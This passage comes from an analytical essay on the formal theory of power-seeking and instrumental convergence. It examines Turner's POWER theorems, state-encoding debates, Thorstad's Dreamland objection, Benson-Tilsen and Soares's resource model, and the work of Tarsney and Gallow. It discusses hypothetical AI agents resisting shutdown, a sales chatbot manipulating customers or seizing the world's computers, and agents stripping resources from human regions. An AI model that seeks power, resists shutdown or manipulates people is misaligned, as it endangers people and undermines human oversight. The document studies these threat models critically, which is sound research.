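The limit adds up along a path. The far corner of a room is four steps from the doorway, so at γ = 0.99 and with uniform rewards, the POWER of the two cells differs by at most 0.02. This difference vanishes as γ approaches 1, because a sufficiently patient agent can settle in the best of the 19 cells wherever it starts. The best of 19 uniform rewards averages 19/20, so the POWER of every cell approaches 0.95. The doorway is useful because paths cross it, but an agent standing there has no options that it lacked in the corner.

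Passing through a one-way door can even lower POWER. If the agent cannot return to the first room once it has entered the doorway, Proposition 5.5 no longer applies. A very patient agent then has POWER of 0.95 in the first room, where all 19 cells are available, 10/11 (about 0.91) in the doorway, where ten are, and 0.90 in the second room. An agent that wants something in the second room must still pass through the doorway, but it gives up options at each step.

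### How the planning horizon moves the peak

For a very short-sighted agent, POWER depends almost entirely on how many cells the agent can occupy next. If each cell's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of n cells has an average reward of n/(n + 1). In the two-room map, the centre of a room offers five choices, including staying put, so its POWER is about 5/6. The doorway offers three, so its POWER is about 3/4, tied with the corners for the lowest on the map.

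In a maze of narrow corridors, the same calculation gives about 2/3 at a dead end, 3/4 along a corridor and 4/5 at a three-way junction. Computed POWER at γ = 0.01 follows this order throughout the maze. Junctions near the edge have about the same POWER as those in the middle, because the agent gives little weight to distant rewards.

At γ = 0.99, the highest POWER moves to a small group of cells near the middle of the maze, including a junction that is at most seven steps from every other cell. A junction near the edge, at least ten steps from the opposite corner, no longer has as much POWER. The same shift appears on an irregular grid of 220 cells as γ rises from 0.1 to 0.99. Far-sighted agents have more reason than short-sighted ones to prefer the same few positions, which suggests that several far-sighted agents might compete for them.

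But a heat map can exaggerate that preference. If its colours run from the lowest POWER in the maze to the highest, the central cells stand out even when the range is narrow. The range is narrow here because, by Proposition 5.5, the POWER of two neighbouring cells can differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A central position saves the agent some travelling time but doesn't let it reach any new part of the maze.

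Doorways often benefit from this effect because they tend to be central. In the two-room map, the doorway is 2.7 steps from the other cells on average, compared with 4.6 for a far corner. A far-sighted agent therefore does slightly better in the doorway than in the corner. But some bottlenecks are far from almost everything, such as the door to a cupboard at the edge of a large building.

### What a substitute changes

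If a second doorway is added between the same two cells, the agent no longer needs the first, even though the first has the same neighbours and the same cells within reach as before. If one doorway closes, the agent can use the other. Shortest paths between the rooms now divide equally between the two doorways, and the betweenness of the first falls from 0.53 to 0.24. The cells on either side are still strict bottlenecks because both doorways open onto them. Similarly, two airports on the same access road can substitute for each other, but travellers to either one still need the road.

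In Menache and colleagues' maze, where two passages are substitutes, their cut selects both, even if the agent has mostly used one. This makes sense for a learner, which can use a routine for reaching either passage. It also means that two positions can form a bottleneck together when neither is one alone, so someone who wanted to control access would have to hold both.

A hub keeps its POWER when a substitute is added, such as a second airport with identical flights on the traveller's map. For a far-sighted traveller with uniform rewards, taking some flight is still the best choice with probability 3/4. If the two airports differ only in how pleasant they are to pass through, each is the best choice with probability 3/8. The prediction that travellers will fly is therefore as strong as before, but the prediction that they will use a particular airport is half as strong.

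Most real substitutes are imperfect, so how much an agent depends on a bottleneck varies with its next-best route and how heavily it discounts delayed rewards. Suppose the alternative to the doorway is a tunnel that takes ten steps longer. The doorway then fails the strict test, but every shortest path between the rooms still crosses it. Losing it would delay the rewards in the second room by ten steps, which multiplies their value by γ¹⁰, leaving about 90% at γ = 0.99 and about 35% at γ = 0.9.

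The examples fill all four combinations of hub and bottleneck, where a hub leads to more outcomes than the alternatives do.

| | Bottleneck | Not a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| **Hub** | The only airport: it leads to three cities, and closing it cuts off all three. | One of two airports with the same flights: it leads to three cities, and closing it cuts off none. |
| **Not a hub** | The two-way doorway between the rooms: it leads nowhere that other cells don't, but closing it separates the rooms. | A corner of a room: it leads nowhere that other cells don't, and the agent can do without it on any trip between other cells. |

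## How splitting, merging and linking states changes the result

The traveller's map has one state for the village and one for each of the three cities. Another modeller might give every house in the village its own state, or merge the three cities into one. Either choice would change the probability that going to the airport is the right move, even though the places themselves would be the same.

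### Splitting the village and merging the cities

On the original map, going to the airport, H, is optimal with probability 3/4 for a far-sighted traveller with independent, uniform rewards. Now suppose the traveller can settle in any of nine houses in the village, D. If each house has its own state and independent reward, there are twelve outcomes, each equally likely to be the best. Only three lie beyond the airport, so H is optimal with probability 3/12. D is now the better hub, with POWER 9/10 against H's 3/4.

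The result depends on the rewards as well as the states. If all nine houses always have the same reward, the traveller gains nothing by choosing among them, and the probability returns to 3/4. If the houses stand in three streets and only the street matters, the village has three independent rewards, as the airport does, and the probability is 1/2. Small differences between houses change the probability only slightly. If each house is worth the village's reward plus or minus up to 0.05, the best of the nine is worth about 0.04 more than the village's reward on average, and H is optimal with probability 0.71.

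Merging A, B and C into one state, "a city", with a single uniform reward also lowers the probability to 1/2, because the map no longer shows that the traveller can pick the best of three. A modeller can correct for this by giving the merged state a reward distributed as the best of three uniform draws, which makes H optimal with probability 3/4 again.

| Map | POWER at H | POWER at D | Probability that H is optimal |
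|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Nine houses, separate rewards | 3/4 | 9/10 | 1/4 |
| Nine houses, three streets | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Nine houses, one shared reward | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Cities merged, one uniform reward | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Counting permutations instead of assuming uniform rewards doesn't avoid the problem. A traveller who values each of the village's nine houses at 5 and the three cities at 10, 3 and 2 should fly. But if we permute all twelve values, the 10 lands on a house in nine cases out of twelve, so the village is the better choice in three quarters of the permutations. This happens because the permutations separate the nine house values, which belong together. If we merge the houses first and then permute 10, 5, 3 and 2, the airport is the better choice in three quarters of the permutations.

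### A hub that exists only on the map

Merging can also create options that nobody has. Suppose ten people each own a million, but each million is in a trust that pays for only one thing, and it is a different thing for each person, such as a house, a medical degree or a boat. None of them has any choice, so with uniform rewards each has POWER 1/2. A modeller might merge their situations into one state, "owns a million", and keep every arrow that left any of them. The merged state has ten exits and POWER 10/11. It also looks like a bottleneck, because deleting it cuts off ten outcomes, while deleting any one of the original states cuts off only one.

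The merged state breaks the Markov property because the owner's next options depend on which trust holds the money, and the state no longer records that. A more careful merge would average the arrows instead of collecting them. If the owner is equally likely to hold any of the ten trusts, the merged state gets a single action, "spend", which leads to each outcome with probability 1/10. Its POWER is then 1/2, the correct value.

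If people could pick their trust before receiving the money, the choice would be real, but they would make it before they owned the million. Becoming a millionaire would then close off nine options and lower POWER from 10/11 to 1/2.

A million in an ordinary bank account is different, because its owner can spend it on any of the ten things. To show that money is a hub, one has to show that a single person with money could have ended up in many different places, not just that different people with money did.

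### Shortcuts, return paths and tolls

Modellers also choose which links to draw. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that home and the airport carry no reward, so nobody wants to commute through them, and that the traveller is far-sighted unless stated otherwise. The original map has four possible trips between places other than the airport, from home to A, B, C and D. Three go through H, so H's betweenness, as a share of possible trips, is 3/4.

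A direct bus from home to A is a shortcut. It doesn't change which outcomes the traveller can reach from home or from the airport, and it leaves the POWER of H at 3/4. But only two of the four shortest trips now use the airport, so its betweenness falls to 1/2. The probability that the traveller must go there also falls to 1/2, since a traveller who wants A can take the bus.

A return path has nearly the opposite effect. Suppose there is no bus, but a train runs from the village back home. From D, the traveller can now reach all four outcomes instead of one, and the POWER of D rises from 1/2 to 4/5. That is more than the airport's 3/4, because someone at the airport can no longer settle in the village. The airport's betweenness is still 3/4, since it lies on six of the eight possible trips, and the best outcome still lies beyond it in three cases out of four. A traveller who sought POWER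 would therefore go to the village, while one who sought the best outcome would usually go to the airport. This is why Proposition 6.9's conclusion about POWER requires that there be no such return path.

The effect of a toll depends on how the traveller pays it. If the airport charges a single toll c on arrival, it is the right move with a probability of about

3γ/4 − c(1 − γ).

A toll of 1 cancels the reward from one step in the best possible place. It lowers the probability that H is optimal from 0.675 to 0.575 at γ = 0.9, but only from 0.743 to 0.733 at γ = 0.99. As Turner and colleagues note, optimal policies ignore such temporary rewards at γ = 1. The toll doesn't change the POWER of H at any discount rate, because the formula leaves out the reward on arrival. By contrast, a city tax of 0.25 per step matters however patient the traveller is, lowering the POWER of H to 1/2 and the probability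 that H is optimal to about 1/2.

The traveller may also be unable to pay, in which case home has to be split into two states, one with the fare and one without. The traveller can reach four outcomes with the fare, which gives POWER 4/5, but only the village without it, which gives POWER 1/2. Here, having the fare changes what the traveller can reach, whereas the other tolls only change how much a trip is worth.

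Betweenness reflects none of this if it measures routes by their number of steps. If it uses the cheapest routes instead, a small price difference can change it too much. For example, two identical airports each lie on half of the routes from home to the cities. A one-penny toll at one airport moves every cheapest route to the other, even though the two remain almost perfect substitutes.

### When the state records the past

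A more radical change is to include a record of the agent's past actions in the state. In the thread *TurnTrout comments on Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter called Ofer imagined a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state, because the blog will differ. The map of states therefore becomes a tree. If the agent has the same number of actions in every state, every branch splits in the same way, and all the states that the agent can reach in a given number of steps have equal POWER.

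Suppose the traveller on the map always has three buttons to press, which lead to A, B and C at the airport but do nothing in the village. If the state records which button was pressed, the village also leads to three final states, such as "in the village, having pressed 1". With independent rewards, the village and the airport then both have POWER 3/4, and each is the better choice with probability 1/2. A second round of button presses would give nine final states on each side.

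TurnTrout replied that one can make POWER give odd results by "making really weird modelling choices", and that the theorems do not cover infinitely many states or agents that see only part of the state. Ofer answered that a finite tree is enough, and that the case is not contrived. If a state fully describes the world, down to the position of every atom, different actions will nearly always leave different traces. A security camera whose recording is part of the state would have the same effect as the blog.

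Turner pointed out that the log keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent is blown up, when the camera has nothing left to record. Ofer had already agreed that the tree is not regular if the agent can lose its influence over the environment, so the results about shutdown can still hold. But Ofer also described an agent locked in a box where its choices still leave traces. Like the traveller pressing dead buttons in the village, this agent affects the rest of the world no more than if it were switched off, yet its tree keeps branching as any other agent's does.

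In Tarsney's decision trees, exactly one path leads to each point, so every point already represents a history. Positions can still be unequal, because branches need not split evenly. The trees assign utility only to final outcomes, and the modeller still has to decide which endings count as different outcomes.

### What fixes the grouping

Turner (2021) argues in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* that the theorems do not depend on the modeller's taste, even though redrawing the state diagram can change the answer from 3/4 to 1/4. An agent that learns to act takes in an encoding of its situation, such as an image of the screen, and produces an encoded action, such as a number that stands for a button. Once the designers have chosen these two encodings, the environment determines which state follows which.

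Turner's example is again Pac-Man, where the case for avoiding ghosts rests on there being a single "game over" state. A critic might say that this state is really "5 googolplex" states that look alike to us (a googolplex is 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰). Turner accepts that optimal players would then tend to run into the ghost, since dying would give them the most choice. But the critic is making a factual claim about the encoding, and for Pac-Man it is false that the encoding distinguishes that many versions of the final screen and that a reward function could value each one differently.

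Adam Shimi replied in the comments that the subjectivity has only moved to the encoding, which the designers are free to choose. An encoding of Pac-Man could have just three states: the start, caught by the ghost, and living happily ever after. Survival and death would then each have one outcome, so staying alive would have no advantage. Shimi thinks the extremes are impractical, because a three-state encoding is too crude for an agent that has to play well and one with vast numbers of identical endings is too unwieldy to use. Shimi expects most reasonable encodings between these extremes to agree about which actions seek power.

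Turner agrees that the encoding need not be unique, and proposes making predictions by starting with the real environment, listing the encodings designers might use, assigning each a distribution of likely goals, and applying the theorems. The forecast then includes uncertainty about the encoding. For example, if there is an 80% chance that an agent treats the village as one outcome and a 20% chance that the agent treats it as nine separately rewarded ones, the airport is optimal with probability 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.65.

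This is a good answer to the objection that the choice of encoding is arbitrary, but it means that the environment alone does not determine the result. Turner thinks it plausible that the choice of encoding makes little difference in practice, but does not claim that it does. The answer depends on the systems people build, and it is harder to work out for a general-purpose assistant than for Pac-Man, whose screen shows everything that matters in the game.

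### The chatbot salesperson

Ofer tested Turner's answer with a sales chatbot. Each episode is one conversation with a customer, and the state is all the text they have both written. If the chatbot can keep adding messages after the customer closes the browser, the map is a regular tree, and with independent rewards POWER is the same everywhere. Turner agreed and saw no problem, because no kind of message is useful for most goals over such texts.

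Ofer objected that a capable enough chatbot might manipulate or hack the customer, gain resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner answered that Ofer had switched between two maps. The text map contains no resources, and its tree would no longer be regular if the customer could shut the chatbot down for saying something strange. Making the chatbot more capable wouldn't change the result either, because optimal policies are already as capable as possible, and those on the text map show no common tendency.

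Ofer then explained that the intended state was the position of every atom in a world like ours, not the text. To avoid the question of what happens when someone switches off the chatbot's computer, Ofer proposed that the computer is outside the world and the chatbot's messages just appear in it. Turner thought this made the problem worse for Ofer, because if nothing in the world can stop the messages, the chatbot cannot gain or lose power. It writes one message after another whatever happens, and every goal that favours taking over the world can be rearranged to favour any other sequence of messages.

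Ofer replied with the example of maximising the customer's payments, a goal for which the best message might well be one that takes over most of the world's computers. Turner did not dispute this, but said that instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals. Ofer argued that goals with short descriptions should get more weight, because real AI systems are more likely to have them. Turner accepted that POWER can include such weights, but doubted that they alone would restore convergence, since "write these three words first" is also a simple goal.

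By this point Turner and Ofer agreed on the mathematics. Turner granted that the goals people might give a real agent have a lot of structure, and that one should still expect convergence among them. The convergence disappears only when every history gets its own independent reward. Ofer held that adding a log which affects nothing else can't change whether power is useful, so any definition that implies otherwise must be wrong. Turner thought they were talking past each other and ended the exchange.

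Ofer's log shows that a count over every possible assignment of rewards to states measures nothing of interest once the states are detailed enough, because nearly all of those assignments are about the log. Turner's reply shows that the remedy requires an assumption about goals, which pointing to a complicated world full of people and money doesn't supply.

### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the same sensitivity to argue against the results about shutdown. In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent can enter one of two rooms or a shutdown state it can never leave. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network in which every state leads directly to every other and none leads out. The states are harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Turner and colleagues'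 theorem then implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland.

On the traveller's map, this amounts to splitting D. If D stands for shutdown and H for staying active, replacing D with 27 separately rewarded dreams makes Dreamland the right choice with probability 27/30. Thorstad sees a dilemma for anyone who relies on the theorems. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger is easy to remove by telling agents about Dreamland. If they say instead that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dreams are much alike and value them equally, then the agent would treat 27 dreams much as it treats one shutdown state, and it is no longer clear why we should infer anything about shutdown from the number of states either.

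Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, which is the better one because adding sheep to the map does not give an agent preferences about sheep. Agents built for work in the world would probably have the same reward, or nearly the same, in every dream, so the whole network would count as one outcome, like nine houses with one shared reward.

Counting states can still be meaningful, however. The states that an active agent can reach differ in ways that matter to many goals, such as whether a disease has a cure or a bridge stands, so someone could consistently count those states separately and the dreams as one. But the argument then depends on which differences matter to the agent's goals. The theorems assume an answer to that question, so a defender of the shutdown result has to argue for the answer separately, as Thorstad demands.

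### Merging states that behave alike

Computer scientists' standard rule for deciding when two states can be merged is called bisimulation. Givan, Dean and Greig (2003), in *Equivalence Notions and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, adapted it from the study of concurrent programs. Two states are equivalent if they have the same reward and if each action has the same probability of leading from either state into any given group of equivalent states. To find the groups, one first sorts the states by reward. One then splits any group whose members have different probabilities of reaching some group under the same action, and repeats until no group needs splitting. An optimal policy for the merged model is also optimal for the original.

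The rule gives sensible results on the earlier examples. It merges the nine houses if they share the same reward but not if their rewards differ. It keeps the ten trusts separate because "spend" leads from each to an outcome with a different reward, which prevents the false hub. If rewards don't depend on the log of button presses, the rule removes the log and restores the original map.

But bisimulation applies to one reward function at a time, and POWER averages over many. When every state draws its own independent reward, no two rewards match, so bisimulation merges nothing. If we ignore rewards and compare only the links, it merges too much. As long as every action is available in every state, we can put the whole map into a single group, because every action leads from that group back into it. So we can't use bisimulation to count a map's outcomes until we specify which goals we are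 considering.

Looser rules have the same limitation. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) orders five such rules from finest to coarsest. One of the coarser rules merges two states if each action has the same best achievable value in both. This is safe for an agent with a fixed goal, but those values may differ between the two states if the goal changes. The coarsest rule merges states that share a best action. It can mislead even an agent with a fixed goal, because the best policy on the merged map may be poor in the original.

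Exact matches are also rare outside toy examples. A commenter in *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?* points out that there may be no way to sort an agent's possible histories into finitely many states that preserves the environment's exact behaviour. An algorithm that learns its own states must therefore approximate, and someone has to decide how much error to accept. Even if each merge joins only nearly identical states, small differences can add up over many merges, so that a house may end up in the same state as a palace.

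### Counting features instead of states

Turner's later work addresses the missing assumption about goals. Designers reward things the agent can bring about, such as dots eaten, goals scored or cubes solved, rather than assigning a separate number to each of a trillion states. Most permutations of such a reward function are implausible, because they give one screen a high value and a nearly identical one a low value for no reason. Turner therefore assumes that rewards depend on a list of features, and permutes the feature weights instead of the state rewards.

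In the simplest example, an agent can go left, where the final places are all marked with triangles, or right, where they are marked with circles and stars. The original theorems guarantee only that at least half of the permutations of any reward function favour going right. If the reward depends only on the shape, at least two thirds of the permutations of the shape weights favour going right. The number of places that share a shape then makes no difference, so a modeller can't change the result by splitting the triangle places into more places. Similarly, if a traveller's goals distinguish the village from each city but not one house from another, the nine houses count as one destination and the airport is optimal with probability 3/4.

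The choice of features can also remove the advantage of a hub. Suppose the only feature is population, and travellers are equally likely to prefer large places and small ones. Those who prefer large places fly to the largest city and the rest go to the village, so the airport is optimal with probability 1/2 however many cities it serves. Turner similarly warns that features that record little more than survival or death can turn a thousand-to-one advantage into an even split.

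When goals can depend on the past, the probability that the airport is optimal depends heavily on which differences between histories count. Suppose the traveller presses one of three buttons on each of three days. Beyond the airport, each press selects that day's city, while in the village the buttons still do nothing. If every sequence of presses and places has its own independent value, there are 27 possible histories on each side, and the airport is optimal with probability 1/2. If only the final place matters, the probability is 3/4. If the whole sequence of places matters but the presses do not, there are 27 possible histories beyond the airport and one in the village, so the probability is 27/28. Turner likewise describes instrumental convergence as nonexistent for arbitrary goals about actions and observations together, moderate for goals about states, and strong for goals about observations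 alone.

The features approach requires judgement about which features to list and what range of weights to allow, especially which signs. The list has to match what the agent's goals depend on rather than what an observer finds natural. To show why signs matter, Turner discusses an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II for a reward equal to a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any weight is positive, a well-trained agent stays alive and gathers as much of that resource as it can. If all the weights are negative, it throws its resources away and does not care whether it loses.

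Staying alive is a means in this example, but gathering resources is not, because the agent is rewarded for the resources themselves. A feature such as "amount of money held" would build the same result into any model of an economy. To test whether money is useful as a means, the modeller has to leave it out of the goals and check whether optimal policies still gather it.

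## Formal models of resources that serve any goal

Splitting home into one state with the fare and one without shows whether the traveller can fly, but it does not yet define "having more money". If the fare is one coin, a second coin adds nothing, because nobody on this map flies twice. Whether more coins are better than fewer depends on what the modeller lets coins do.

A model of resources has to record what the agent holds and specify which actions those holdings allow and how actions use up or add to them.

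Turner and colleagues include none of this in their theorems. Thorstad notes that they also give no extended argument for their conjecture that far-sighted agents accumulate resources.

### Regions and a shared pool

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) builds resources into its model. It divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. The agent holds a pool of resources and at each time step decides how much to send to each region. The amount it sends determines which actions it can take there, though it can always do nothing without using any resources. Each action returns some resources, which may be more or less than the agent put in. The pool for the next step is everything returned plus whatever the agent held back.

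Besides fuel and raw materials, the pool can include machines that make certain conversions possible, such as turning ore into steel. A modeller can represent space travel by making the agent's actions in a distant region have no effect until the agent has spent the resources needed to get there.

The agent's goal is a sum over regions,

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

and only the final state counts. An agent is indifferent to a region if its utility there is the same whatever happens. Anything it does in such a region is purely a means to something elsewhere.

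### Free and cheap lunches

Suppose an agent wants to light as many rooms of a building as it can. It starts with three units of energy, and lighting a room uses one unit. The agent doesn't care what happens to the field next door. It can light three rooms if it ignores the field, but seven if it first puts two units into a solar panel there and gets back those two plus four more.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a *cheap lunch* if every action in it returns at least the resources it used and at least one action produces something new. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans for other regions if it borrows only resources that those plans leave idle.

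By the first theorem, if an agent is indifferent to a region and has an optimal strategy compatible with a cheap lunch there, then at least one optimal strategy takes new resources from that region. The proof adds the lunch to the original strategy. The resource pool never falls below its level under the original strategy, so the agent can still do everything it planned elsewhere, and it doesn't care what happens to the region itself.

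That shows only that gathering resources does no harm. The second theorem shows that *every* optimal strategy takes new resources from the region if they allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them. Seven lit rooms are better than three, so every optimal plan takes resources from the field.

The third theorem extends this to agents that care only slightly about the region. If the difference between the best and worst states of the field is worth three rooms to the agent, it still builds the panel, because building is worth seven rooms and leaving the field untouched is worth at most six. If an untouched field is worth five rooms more than a field with a panel, leaving it untouched is worth eight rooms and building is still worth seven, so the agent doesn't build.

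The definition of a cheap lunch requires every single action to return what it used. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example because they use energy at first and return it later, but a panel meets the definition only if the modeller treats building it and waiting for it to return that energy as one step. Trade doesn't qualify, even when it is favourable, because the resource pool is a set of particular items, and someone who swaps an apple for two oranges doesn't get the apple back.

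### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares work through a toy example in which each region is a row of bits, set to 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but weights some regions more than others. Burning a bit requires no energy, so it is a free lunch.

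Suppose region G contains four 0s and has weight 1, while region H contains two 1s and two 0s and has weight 0. If the agent stays out of H, it has to burn two of G's bits to change the other two, and it scores 2. If it burns all of H, it can change all four of G's bits and score 4.

Giving H more weight changes what the agent does there, but the agent still interferes. At a weight of 0.6, it keeps H's two 1s and burns the two 0s. At any weight above 1, it fills H with 1s, to G's detriment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask us to imagine that people live in H. They argue that these people are unlikely to get what they want in either case, because their preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's.

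Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, who could make H's weight large. The agent would then move resources into the human region instead of out of it. This is a fair objection to any claim that the theorems predict disaster. But a large weight helps people only if the 1s the agent counts in their region resemble what they care about.

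### More resources never remove an action

The proofs depend on one assumption, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares state in passing: "resources can only lead to more freedom of action". The rules of the pool guarantee this, because an agent with a larger pool can still carry out every plan that was possible with a smaller one. It can send each region what it would have sent before and leave the rest in the pool, where it keeps indefinitely without loss.

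Real holdings can break this assumption, because having more can close an option. Suppose a grant is open only to people with savings of no more than 10,000. Someone who inherits 12,000 can no longer apply. If they can give away 2,000 without consequences, they can apply again and the assumption holds. If the grant's rules also count money that applicants have given away, the inheritance has closed the option permanently.

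The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes subtler drawbacks of having more options. Choosing takes longer, which is why people sometimes prefer a curated list, and having more options than others can cause resentment and damage relationships. The model leaves out both the effort of choosing and other people's resentment.

Gathering resources also takes no time away from other actions, because the agent acts in every region at every step and only the final state counts. This assumption matters for what Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude about the real world. Some writers expect powerful machines to leave people alone because space contains far more energy than the Earth does, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that one would have to show that stripping the Earth used more resources than it yielded. They find that implausible, since each square metre of land receives around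 ten million joules of sunlight a day.

That answer is right within their model, where mining asteroids doesn't interfere with anything the agent does on Earth. An agent that could do only one thing at a time might leave a poor region alone because another action would serve its goal better. Gallow's example is an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to gather resources first, since that would delay the delivery.

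### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney objects that a result with such specific rules for regions and resources gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. Tarsney's decision trees assume much less. Each strategy in a tree amounts to a *lottery*, a list of final outcomes with a probability for each. An agent's position is more powerful if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

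One way a set of lotteries can be larger than another is for the smaller set to lie entirely inside it, without touching its edge. Tarsney calls this *interiority*. Suppose travel to the three cities is unreliable. A traveller without money reaches the intended city with probability 0.5 and ends up in each of the others with probability 0.25. With money, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The traveller with money can still produce any lottery that was available without it by choosing a target at random, and can also shift the probabilities further in every direction.

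Suppose the traveller has a voucher for flights to Cairo instead of money. The voucher raises the chance of reaching Cairo from 0.5 to 0.8 for someone who aims for it and leaves the other lotteries unchanged. This is mere *inclusion*. Nobody is worse off with the voucher, but someone who likes Cairo least gains nothing from it.

Tarsney then considers an agent with random goals. The goals may come from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no pattern of preferences, provided the agent almost never values all outcomes equally. If one position merely includes the other, an agent that breaks ties at random is more likely than not to choose the larger. Under interiority, it chooses the larger with probability 1 (Proposition 2).

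The proof starts with the agent's favourite lottery in the smaller set. That lottery is not on the edge of the larger set, so the agent can shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one and still have an available lottery. The larger set therefore always contains something strictly better. In the example, the gain from having money is

0.3 × (value of the best city − average value of the other two),

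which is above zero for everyone except a traveller who values all three cities equally.

Tarsney gives money, energy and compute as examples of resources that expand options in this way, but the proof shows that this is a strong idealisation. If there is even one goal that money does nothing for, the larger option set extends no further in that direction, so it still includes the smaller set but no longer contains it in its interior. If money makes some outcome harder to bring about, such as a life of voluntary poverty, even inclusion can fail. Tarsney accepts that real options will rarely, if ever, rank this neatly, because most choices rule something out.

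Proposition 2 also implies that agents will take some risk to get the better position. For a traveller who values the three cities at 1, 0.5 and 0, the best available lottery is worth 0.625 without money and 0.85 with it. This traveller would accept up to a 26% chance of being sent to the worst city in return for having money otherwise. Every agent with preferences among the cities would accept some risk, but the amount depends on those preferences.

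### Why no ranking works for every agent

Most pairs of positions are not related by inclusion or interiority, so Tarsney also tries looser comparisons. In one, the modeller may relabel outcomes before comparing the sets, much as Turner and colleagues do when they look for copies. If the smaller set then fits inside the larger without touching its edge, a random agent is still more likely than not to choose the larger. If it fits but touches the edge, the agent may be equally likely to choose either.

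According to Proposition 5, no ranking that covers every pair of positions can predict which position in a pair a random agent is more likely to choose, unless we know more about how its goals are distributed.

The proof compares two kinds of help. Suppose a traveller with four possible destinations can hire a guard or a guide. The guard rules out one destination of the traveller's choice, leaving each of the other three with probability 1/3. The guide raises the probability of one chosen destination to 1/2 and leaves each of the others with 1/6. Suppose also that a destination is worth 1 if the traveller would be happy there and 0 otherwise. A traveller who would be happy in all but one place, whom Tarsney calls easy to please, has an expected value of 1 with the guard and 5/6 with the guide. A traveller who would be happy in only one place, whom Tarsney calls hard to please, has an expected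 value of 1/3 with the guard and 1/2 with the guide.

For any four values, the guard is better exactly when the middle two sum to more than the best and worst combined. POWER gives each position a number, but the positions' ranking can change with the distribution of goals. With independent, uniform rewards, the guard and the guide are both worth 0.6 on average. Squaring every reward makes middling places less attractive, and the guide is then worth 0.44 on average and the guard 0.42.

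A prediction that an agent will gather "power" may not specify which kind. Protection against disaster and a better chance of an ideal outcome can both be useful for many goals, but agents may disagree about which is worth more.

The prediction is firmer when agents could gain a great deal of power. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. The traveller who values the cities at 1, 0.5 and 0 would accept up to a 37.5% chance of ending up in the worst city to try for absolute power if starting without money, but only 15% if starting with it. Tarsney concludes that we may learn a good deal from convergence about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, but little about agents in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life,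 and even the most powerful people cannot hope for near-absolute power.

### Useful to have, but worth getting?

Both models assume that an agent pursues whatever it wants on balance, counting any harm done in getting a resource as well as the resource's usefulness. Thorstad, for example, has a use for money but would not rob a bank to get it. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's terms, the bank is a region to which Thorstad is far from indifferent. The harm there outweighs the gain elsewhere, so the condition of their third theorem fails. Thorstad is still happy to pursue money in other ways, such as earning a monthly salary.

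The model is poorly suited to some scruples because the agent's utility depends only on the final state of the world. Stealing a sum of money might leave the world in much the same final state as earning it, so a modeller who wants the agent to object to theft has to include where the money came from in the state.

Gallow uses an example that doesn't involve scruples to show that an agent may not pursue a resource even if it would be useful. Being a billionaire might well help Gallow achieve things, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time it would take and the attempt could fail. Whether an agent pursues a resource depends on whether it is worth more than what the agent gives up to get it.

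One reply is that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources with few downsides. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about its desires, which are supposed to be unknown. That holds for the tedium of making a fortune, but it is less convincing when acquiring a resource uses up some of the same resource. The energy that goes into making a solar panel can't be used to light rooms, whatever the agent thinks of solar panels, and a better engineer may need less energy to make one.

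### Three biases, none of them towards resources

Gallow also tests convergence with a model in which the agent's desire for each possible history of the world is an independent random draw, symmetric around a common average. A history includes what the agent did, so living in Oslo after ten years of saving is a different outcome from living in Oslo straight away. Unlike in Tarsney's trees, the outcomes the agent can reach by gathering resources first never overlap with those it can reach otherwise, so neither set can include the other. Gallow proves that, for any two complete plans, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one.

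Three biases still appear. Two of them are towards acts that leave less to chance and towards keeping current desires. The value of an act with many possible results averages over many independent desires, so it is less likely to be extreme enough to beat every alternative. In one example with three acts, the agent chooses the most predictable 38% of the time and the least predictable 29%. The agent is biased towards keeping its current desires because, with new ones, it may later choose something it doesn't want now.

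The third is towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose the agent sees one prize a day for five days and can either take that day's prize or wait for the next. Waiting on the first day is right with probability 4/5, because the best prize is equally likely to come on any of the five days.

Gallow argues that this last bias isn't a preference for resources, or even for survival. In one example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Many more plans begin with a round of roulette than with the safe option, so an agent that picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to play. Gallow finds no bias towards gathering resources or developing technology. If anything, the first bias may count against new technology, because its results are hard to predict.

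### Improving technology first

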